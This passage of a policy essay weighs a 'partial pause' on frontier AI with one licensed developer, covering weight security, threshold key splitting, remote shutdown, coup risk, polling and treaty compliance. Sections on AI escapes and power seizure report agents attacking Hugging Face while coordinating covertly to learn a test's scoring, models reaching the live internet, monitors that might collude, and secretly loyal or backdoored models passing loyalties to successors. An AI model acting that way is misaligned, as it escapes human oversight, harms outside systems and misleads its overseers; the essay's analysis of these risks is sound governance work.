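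This conflicts with benefit sharing, because a developer that promises worldwide access to its model needs fast outside connections. It could keep its newest model in an isolated building and sell an older one, but the excluded countries would then get second-best AI in return for giving up their own.

### How secure are the companies now?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 newsletter article, judges that frontier companies are broadly at SL3, so they might stop a criminal gang but not a determined state. It notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. But it also lists lapses, including a hacker reportedly getting into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and Anthropic accidentally exposing the source code of its Claude Code application in March 2026. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres, says some developers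 have even kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

Outside contractors are another weakness. A few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider alerted the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the breach within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A state laboratory would probably use contractors too.

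Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how far the company is from SL5. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but had not focused on giving the prototypes equally strong physical protection. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it may build the models most worth stealing before these improvements are in place.

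Competition is partly to blame for weak security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, says that only SL5 would give real assurance, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone while less careful rivals are pressuring it to move quickly. This is a good argument for a partial pause, since a sole developer could accept slower work without losing customers, though it would still worry about foreign rivals.

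A security rule that applied to every company would remove much of the same pressure. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. A state laboratory would need all four, and verification would be harder because one part of the government would have to inspect another.

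### Universities, state laboratories and multinational bodies

The three kinds of permitted developer would start from very different positions.

| | Universities | State laboratory | Multinational body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Light, and difficult to impose on students and visitors | Government security clearance | Probably by each member, to different standards |
| Sites | One for each university, unless they share | One or a few | One under MAGIC, several under MacAskill's plan |
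| Classified networks | Rare on an ordinary campus | Already in use | Members would have to build one or link their own |
| Main insider risk | Short-term staff and commercial partners | Contractors and disillusioned employees | Staff who put their own government first |

Universities would have to change the most, and they would need to protect their training methods as well as their model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable training method may fit into a few lines of code, and that a researcher can reveal it in a short conversation or by leaving it on a screen. The paper mainly recommends dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. Stopping the most capable states from stealing these secrets could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work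 and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare.

A state laboratory could use existing clearances and secure networks. RAND sets SL5 protection at the equivalent of the American rules for Top Secret intelligence. Those rules do not guarantee security. RAND includes several American intelligence agencies in its examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. The National Security Agency and the CIA both lost hacking tools that later became public.

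A multinational body would be only as secure as its least careful member. The physicist Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British team. The Americans relied on Britain to vet him, and he gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, did the same, so an all-American project would not have been secure either.

In his note for Forethought on an "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill concedes that involving more countries could make security harder. His choice of founders reduces the problem somewhat, because five of the nine already share intelligence with each other. Security would be much harder for a body that included China, since some of its staff would come from the state the other members most wanted to keep out.

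### Is one target easier to defend?

If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer with the same defences. Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought on combining Western projects, say that a single project would also have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection.

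But the risk wouldn't stay at 10%. A single project would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, and these might come earlier, before its defences were ready. Every extra employee and building also gives spies another way in, so a very large project could have more weak points than several smaller companies combined. In the example, the single project would lose its advantage if its risk rose above 41%.

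Governments could also make several companies more secure, by providing protection or requiring it. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but don't know whether the stronger motive to steal them would outweigh this. They think centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skills and would have an even stronger reason to try.

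Having a sole developer therefore protects better against criminals and terrorists than against a rival great power. Before supporting a monopoly, someone who worries mainly about China should want to know whether the developer can reach SL5.

### Splitting the key between countries

An international project would also have to protect its weights from its own members. MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI. He proposes, "if technically feasible", splitting the encrypted weights so that they can be decrypted only if six of the nine founders agree.

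Cryptographers can already split an encryption key, which is a large number, in this way. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, and it relies on simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. Somebody chooses the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, which is its height at x = 0. One person alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point.

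To require six people instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve:

y = K + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

K is the key, and the designer picks the other five numbers at random. Each of the nine founders receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal K, but five leave every value of K possible. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that five points give no hint about K.

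With this method, called threshold secret sharing, three founders could lose their shares without locking everyone out, a thief would have to steal six shares, and any four founders could keep the model locked by withholding theirs.

But any six of the eight founders other than the United States could also unlock the weights without American consent. They would have half of the project's computing power on their own territory to run the model. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept this. The founders could solve this by locking the weights with two keys, one held by the United States and the other split among the remaining eight so that any five could rebuild it. Decryption would still require six founders, always including the United States.

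Secret sharing protects a model much better in storage than once the founders have agreed to use it. Ordinary AI chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the data centre has to decrypt them to run the model. Training also changes the weights at every step and can last for months. The founders would have to leave the model unlocked all that time, and the country hosting the data centre could try to copy it.

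Confidential computing could narrow this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and it must prove which program it is running before it receives the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. A host government would also be unusually hard to defend against, because it could take the chips apart. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for frontier training.

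The founders would also have to trust that nobody had copied the weights before they were encrypted. No group of governments appears to have tried sharing a frontier model this way.

### Shutting down a data centre from abroad

The shutdown switches in MacAskill's plan have the same purpose as the split weights, and Bostrom's AGI Corp has a similar device.

A switch that cut the electricity would be useless once the host's soldiers controlled the building, because they could turn the power back on. A better design would use chips with a built-in licence that only the founders could renew. If the host cut the cable to the outside world, the licence would expire and the chips would stop working. But chips that could withstand the host government may still be years away.

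The founders would also have to protect the codes that renew the licence. A hacker who stole them could keep the chips running against the founders' wishes. A broken connection could also stop the project by accident.

If the host had already taken the weights, a shutdown would also not stop it from running them on other chips. The switch is therefore useful only if the encryption has worked. Both depend on hardware that nobody has yet tested against a government with full control of the building.

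### When the AI gets out

In 2026 AI companies also failed to contain their own systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't realise until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test's scoring system worked.

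Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30. Its models had gained access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment connected them to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had been given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in all these cases the models were deliberately run without their safeguards against hacking, so that testers could see what they could do.

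Any responsible permitted developer would need to run similar tests, so it would also have powerful models with their safeguards switched off. Public ownership wouldn't remove this danger, since the British institute is part of the government. The developer could reduce the risk by testing models only on isolated networks, which would also help keep thieves out. A sole developer with few customers would find this easier than a company whose products have to be online.

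The developer would also need to monitor its models as closely as its staff. A model that sent its own weights to an outside computer would end the monopoly just as a spy who stole them would. Anthropic wants comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 2027, and plans to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that part of the company's monitoring still didn't cover all employees or everything they did on sensitive computers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that AI systems used to assess other models might collude with them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had cooperated with each other, which makes this harder to dismiss.

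An escape from a state laboratory could also cause an international crisis. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies were American and could publish what they knew. If agents from an American military laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. The laboratory could offer evidence, but only by revealing some of its secrets.

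## Who would control the permitted developer?

A law could name who may train frontier AI, but it wouldn't guarantee who controlled that developer. The people with formal authority over the developer may not control it in practice, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

OpenAI had a small-scale dispute over control in November 2023. Its board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff had so much influence because OpenAI couldn't train models without them. If AI systems take over most of that work, the outcome of a similar dispute might depend on whom those systems obey.

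### Who has the right to decide?

Political scientists often judge an institution's legitimacy by whether the people it affects have consented to its authority, whether it follows fair procedures, and whether it gets good results. The ratings below are rough because only companies have trained frontier AI.

| | Consent | Fair procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Weak, since voters don't choose their leaders | Good while research is open, worse once it is secret | No record at the frontier |
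| National government | Good at home if the legislature approves, none abroad | Depends on whether courts and legislators can see secret work | Mixed record with large technical projects |
| International body | Wider, but only from member governments | Depends on the voting rules | No record, and some risk of deadlock |
| Companies | Weak, since only investors and customers choose to take part | Company law protects shareholders more than the public | Proven at building AI, but with serious accidents in 2026 |

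Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a few chief executives had decided for everyone that AGI should exist. A partial pause would at least need a law, so elected representatives would have considered the question. But they could also vote to license five companies, which would then have the same public consent as a state laboratory. The need for public consent therefore supports legislation more than it supports any particular developer.

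Consent can also go out of date. Voters might approve a state laboratory when its models write software, then regret it when those models run the army. An expiry date on the laboratory's authorization would make the legislature vote again.

Secrecy is a problem for fair procedure no matter who trains the AI. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of its members knew what the money was for.

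### How AI could help someone seize power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991 the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, far beyond the systems that existed when they wrote. A leader could replace soldiers, officials and researchers with AI that always obeyed. This might not require a plot. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and designers rushed by the threat of war might never settle what the robots should do when an order was illegal.

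AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that they appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could spread:

1. The head of an AI project replaces most of the researchers with obedient AI systems.
2. The head orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one it helps to build.
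4. The army tests and buys a later model without finding the loyalty.

In 2025 they thought it would be very hard to do this to a leading model secretly, because people would have to do a lot of technical work. That protection disappears if AI does the work.

A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems might not need AI inside the army to seize power. It could use those systems to hack military robots or design its own weapons. It might not have to defeat the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out.

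All of this is more dangerous with a single developer. Every agency would depend on the same models, so one secret loyalty could affect them all, and there would be no equally capable rival system that could be used to check for suspicious behaviour. With no competitors, the developer would also have less reason to share its best models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would be hard if only one institution could train the best models.

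In one fictional scenario, the director of an American government project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his AI. He makes its systems loyal to himself and eventually sends robots to surround the White House. The story shows that somebody could take the first steps toward a coup with good intentions, but it can't show how likely a coup is.

The danger also depends on the type of developer. Someone who took over a university's laboratory would still need to gain control of weapons, whereas a head of state already commands an army and could appoint the director of a government laboratory. Hadshar and Davidson, in their note on merging Western projects, add that a president has limited time and attention, so fewer projects would probably mean closer ties between each project and the government.

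### The One Ring

Some people who worry about a single AGI project compare it to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which would let its owner dominate everyone else. Wise characters refuse the ring because they expect it to corrupt them. If the project became strong enough to take over the world, everyone else would live at its mercy. People who make this comparison think that would be wrong even if the project treated people well, just as slavery is wrong even under a kind master.

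They also doubt that a single project would keep treating people well. People behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are, and a project that no longer needed anyone else would not be under this pressure. It would also attract people who wanted power. The argument is deliberately one-sided, and its proponents accept that a single project might still be the best option available.

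Advocates of a single project could reply that competition might also produce one dominant developer. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to supply to each extra customer, which favours large companies. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead, then protect its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging its rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them. If one developer is going to dominate anyway, it might be better for voters to choose it in advance.

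This is a serious reply, but companies were still overtaking one another in 2026. Governments could also act against a company that became too dominant. A partial pause with one permitted developer would create a monopoly immediately and by law.

An international body might reduce the risk of abuse. MacAskill argues in Forethought's note on an "Intelsat for AGI" that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than one leader picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project. If one country controls it, the risk is 10%. If five of the nine must agree, the risk falls to about 0.09%. But the risk falls this much only if the votes are equal. In MacAskill's design, the United States could make most decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 10%.

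### What would each safeguard stop?

Davidson and colleagues recommend having separate teams handle different stages of development and several people review every piece of code, so that no one person controls the work. This would make it much harder for a single employee to give the model a secret loyalty. After training, the developer could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store copies in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not an existing loyalty. A director who had replaced every team with obedient AI could bypass all these safeguards, so the plan would keep separate human teams in charge of different stages even after AI could do the work.

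AI companies already write model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave. A spec could require a model to follow the law and to refuse to plant loyalties in its successors. If the developer published it, outsiders could object to rules that favoured the director or the ruling party. This would help against systems that were openly loyal to one person, but much less in a constitutional crisis, when two officials might both claim the law was on their side. A spec also wouldn't restrain a version of the model without safeguards, such as those developers use for some tests.

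Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties if they had access to the weights, training data and code. But under a partial pause, the permitted developer would soon have the best AI tools for these audits, and those tools might have the same secret loyalties. Auditors could instead use models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had trained before the pause, though these would fall further behind the developer's models each year.

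Protected whistleblowers could expose a plot that needed human help. In a secret state laboratory, they would need a safe way to reach legislators or an independent inspector, because talking to a journalist could be a crime. American federal agencies have inspectors general for this purpose. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Davidson and colleagues suggest making AI systems whistleblowers too, by setting them up to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup, but this safeguard would fail if somebody turned the alerts off.

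Wider access would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage. People who protect critical computer systems could get the strongest hacking tools first. All the main political parties, and some foreign governments, could have AI advisers as good as the president's. But wider access would also increase the risk of theft or misuse.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that safeguards inside a single project can fully replace competition. A company with rivals has to offer good products to survive, while a monopoly's safeguards are only policies, which a government can reverse. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its safeguards. Perhaps nothing would, but the safeguards could still provide a warning. If a leader had to dismiss the auditors and cut off the legislature before seizing power, those steps would alert opponents while they could still act.

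### A body that only does the initial training

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that trains models for companies to adapt and sell. In a stricter version, the permitted developer would do only the initial training, the tests for catastrophic risks and any further training those tests required. It would supply the model to more than five competing companies and could not sell services to the public or use its AI for political lobbying.

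This would deal well with ordinary monopoly abuses, such as high prices and poor service. It would do less to prevent a coup, because the developer would still have the strongest model before anyone else. The developer would also have AI agents that could do research, since it would need to build them to test how dangerous they were. And a secret loyalty might survive the companies' own training. In 2024 Anthropic researchers gave models hidden behaviours and found that some persisted through later safety training.

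The developer would also decide which companies received the model, so it could punish a critic by denying it access. Published licence terms and a right of appeal would help prevent this. Regulators would also have to limit how much further the companies trained the model, because reinforcement learning can add so much capability that a company might be doing frontier training itself.

### What does the public want?

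In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

Support is higher for a pause that lasts until a condition is met. In June 2026, 82% of 1,007 likely voters said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show it can be controlled, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and their questions may have encouraged these answers.

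None of this shows support for a permitted developer, because people who want companies to wait may want governments and universities to wait too. Several surveys have asked Americans who should be in charge. Anthropic commissioned the largest, which YouGov conducted online, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. The table also draws on Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), and an older survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), as reported in Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019).

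| Survey | Americans surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Who should manage AI | Companies and government together |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whether they trust AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% do |
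| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Adults | Who should determine the path of advanced AI | International scientific organisations, then national agencies; companies came fourth |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above", then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Center for the Governance of AI, published January 2019 | 2,000 adults | Whom they trust to build AI | University researchers 50%, US military 49% |

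The results depend heavily on the answer options. The technology industry came first in the Fox News poll only because the poll split government into three options, which together got 61%. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have distrusted every institution on the list. The list also didn't include universities, and the survey in which universities came first predates ChatGPT.

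A national monopoly would divide Americans. In 2026, 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Another 47% considered big government the greater threat.

The best international evidence is about regulating AI rather than building it. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised the chance that someone chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Government control and international rules each raised it by only about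 3 points.

Those averages combine countries with different preferences. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. An international body would therefore have the least public support in the two countries whose participation it most needs.

### Countries without a vote

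An American monopoly would leave the 96% of people who live elsewhere without a vote. If only MacAskill's nine founding countries took part, about 91% of people would still have no vote, since those countries contain about 9% of the world's population.

Other countries could join later, but only those with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on MacAskill's board. India's free share would be just under 1%, so it would need to buy more to get a seat. The members would also have to replace the temporary treaty with permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. Excluded countries might therefore have to negotiate after the members had AGI, when they would have very little to bargain with. Forethought's note on world government warns that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough.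 In that case, countries without a vote in the project would have no say in how the world was run.

Most countries can't afford frontier training today either. Of the experts polled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 68% expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. But Brazil and India are free to try to catch up, which a partial pause would forbid. India has long refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers, because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

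A fairer plan could give excluded countries seats on an oversight board, or end the developer's exclusive right on a fixed date unless those countries agreed to renew it. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing decisions through agreements like the one Britain and the United States signed at Quebec in 1943, which gave Britain a veto over American use of atomic bombs against other countries. Such rights might not last, though. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it needed American aid and wanted technical information in exchange for the veto. Most excluded countries would have even less to bargain with than Britain had.

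## Would excluded companies and countries comply?

A government can fine a company or imprison its executives, but it can't do that to another country. American companies would probably fight a partial pause in court and then obey it. China or India would obey only as long as its leaders thought the arrangement was worth it.

### Would companies defy a ban?

OpenAI and Anthropic would have a very strong financial reason to keep training, because investors have valued them on the expectation of much better models. But a company would struggle to keep a frontier training run secret from its staff, some of whom would want to report it. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to the Los Angeles Times.

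Under that bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would need a federal charter, and one that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Few executives would risk prison largely for the benefit of shareholders, so companies would more likely train right up to the compute threshold, look for training methods that the law didn't count, and lobby to raise the limit.

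### Would the government owe them money?

The constitutional duty to pay for private property applies mainly when the government takes it. Courts are much less likely to order payment when the government only restricts what owners may do with their property.

Two wartime cases illustrate the difference. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. In 1943 the government took possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Court later made it pay for the losses it had caused there.

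A ban on frontier training looks more like the gold mine order, because the companies would keep their chips, models and customers. Their claim would be even weaker if the ban were temporary, since the Court decided in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

The companies could still rely on the test from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. Under that test, judges weigh the owner's financial loss, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Anthropic could argue that it had spent billions under laws that allowed training. The government could reply that investors had plenty of warning, because the companies' own chief executives had been asking for regulation.

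The US government would be much more likely to owe compensation if it seized data centres or model weights for the permitted developer. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must pay raisin growers for crops it made them hand over. No court appears to have decided whether copying a company's weights counts as taking them, but the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984.

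A government that started its own laboratory from scratch might owe the companies little or no compensation, while one that took over OpenAI and Anthropic could owe about $3.25 trillion at their late 2026 valuations. If a government banned training first and bought the companies after their value had collapsed, they would have a good chance of recovering the difference, because courts usually ignore a fall in value caused by the same project for which the government is buying.

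Congress could also compensate companies even if the law didn't require it. In 2004 it ended tobacco quotas and paid farmers and quota owners about $10 billion over ten years. A similar payment to AI companies would be unpopular, but it could shorten the lawsuits and weaken the lobbying.

### Contractors and exiles

Some companies could work for the permitted developer. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI company would want a larger fee, but federal law has long capped the fixed fee on cost-reimbursement research contracts at 15% of the estimated cost. If the state spent $100 billion a year through one contractor, the annual fee could be at most $15 billion. At 25 times annual profit, that business would be worth $375 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's late 2026 valuation. Companies that didn't get the contract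 would have even less reason to cooperate.

A company might move abroad instead. It could easily take its model weights, so a ban would need to control their export from the first day. It would have to leave its data centres behind, and American companies have most of theirs in the United States. The company would then need new chips, and Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell them to it.

American officials already use this approach against Chinese companies. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The department could write similar rules for an American developer that had moved to the Gulf.

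Leaving also might not put a company beyond the reach of its home government. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that claimed to have no headquarters, agreed to pay American authorities $4.3 billion in 2023, and its founder served four months in an American prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025, so enforcement also depends on whether the government wants to enforce the law.

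It would be harder to stop individual researchers from leaving. In the 1950s the American authorities accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies and restricted his movements for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. A partial pause could leave thousands of AI researchers, many of them foreign citizens, without the work they trained for, and other governments would be eager to hire them. The permitted developer could reduce this risk by offering them jobs, even if it didn't need them all.

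### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the closest precedent for asking countries to give up a technology that others keep. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

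The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American promises of protection also helped, because they gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb. In the 1970s the United States used South Korea's dependence on its protection to press it to abandon a secret weapons programme.

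| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partial pause |
|---|---|---|
| What excluded countries give up | Nuclear weapons | Their own frontier AI, for civilian as well as military use |
| What they get | Civilian technology that they can own and run | Access to somebody else's model, and perhaps a share of the profits |
| When the inequality ends | No date, only a promise to negotiate | No date in most proposals |
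| What a cheater needs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium for every bomb | Chips and training, or one copy of the weights |

The AI bargain is weaker than the nuclear one. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, but the same AI model might both design medicines and break into computers. The permitted developer would therefore have to keep control of the model, and could cut off a country that displeased the developer's owners. OpenAI moved to block developers in China from its models in July 2024. A country with its own copy in a local data centre could rely on the model more safely, but it could also seize the weights.

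An excluded country's AI would also fall further behind the frontier every year, whereas a nuclear weapon from 1970 is still a powerful deterrent. The five nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm, so excluded countries would have good reason to want a fixed end date for their exclusion.

On the other hand, most countries have no frontier AI programme to give up, and they might gain a lot from access to better models. A developer can provide that access much more cheaply than a government can build another country a reactor. The chip supply is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear materials. For a country like Kenya, the AI bargain might be better than the nuclear one. China, however, would have to give up a large industry and trust a rival to supply the replacement.

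### Promises and threats

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for a country to comply. Let B be the benefits it gets for complying, G the extra gain if it secretly trains frontier AI and gets away with it, and L the punishment if inspectors catch it. A caught cheater also loses B and never gets G. If p is the chance of being caught, complying is better when

p > G ÷ (G + B + L)

Suppose the gain from cheating (G) is 10, the benefit of complying (B) is 1 and the punishment (L) is 5. The country complies if it expects inspectors to catch it at least 62.5% of the time. Doubling the punishment lowers this threshold to 48%, while doubling the small benefit only lowers it to 59%. But adding 5 to the benefit would work just as well as adding 5 to the punishment, because a cheater who is caught loses the benefit and also suffers the punishment. Real governments don't calculate this neatly,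 and a country might already have a dangerous model when inspectors catch it.

Threats to withhold chips would work well against countries that rely on American suppliers, but less well against China, which has already lost access to the best chips. According to the Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He also said that China had ordered few of them while building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose its best means of pressure. If L falls from 5 to 2 in the example, the required chance of detection rises to 77%.

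Trade threats also invite retaliation. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The tariff truce in force in late 2026 was due to expire on January 10, 2027.

Excluded countries would find it hard to believe promises of security, which are easy to make. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia signed in 1994, but Russia invaded it twenty years later. A promise never to use AI against excluded countries would also be hard to check, since an AI-assisted cyberattack might look like the work of criminals.

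China could also make those countries a competing offer. Xi Jinping has promised to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that could download strong Chinese models for free would need a much better reason to join an American-led ban. But China has drafted limits on exporting its leading models, which could make its offer less attractive.

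### How quickly could a cheater catch up?

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce a dangerous capability after deciding to break the rules. The term comes from nuclear policy. Iran agreed in 2015 to inspections and to limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. This would give other governments time to respond. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by July 2024 American officials put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

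The table gives a rough AI equivalent, assuming that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and that each chip does as much useful work as in the 90-day version of the Apertus run. The times leave out preparation and failed attempts.

| What the cheater starts with | Computation still needed | Time with 20,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods and no useful model | 10^26 FLOP | 9 months | 15 years |
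| Leaked methods that need a third of the computation | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 months | 5 years |
| A leaked model that makes nine-tenths of the training unnecessary | 10^25 | 27 days | 18 months |
| Both | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9 days | 6 months |

Intelligence agencies might miss the smaller site. With no leaks, it would be almost useless. With both leaks, it could finish in six months.

A partial pause makes this problem worse than a total one because the permitted developer would keep producing better methods and models. Its progress could shorten anyone else's breakout time only if those methods or models leaked, or if it sold access to models that could help a cheater with research, since an AI model, unlike uranium, can help produce more of its kind.

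One advocate of a broader pause suggests aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, hoping that the actual time is at least one year. If existing models make that impossible, developers would have to destroy some of the weights. Under a partial pause, the same rule would have to apply to the permitted developer. It might then have to delete its best model whenever somebody leaked a better training method, which would defeat much of the purpose of letting it continue.

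### Would rivals sabotage the project?

A country that couldn't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would expect either to be dominated by it or to suffer when it lost control of its AI. Both outcomes would threaten their survival, so they would rather wreck the project than wait.

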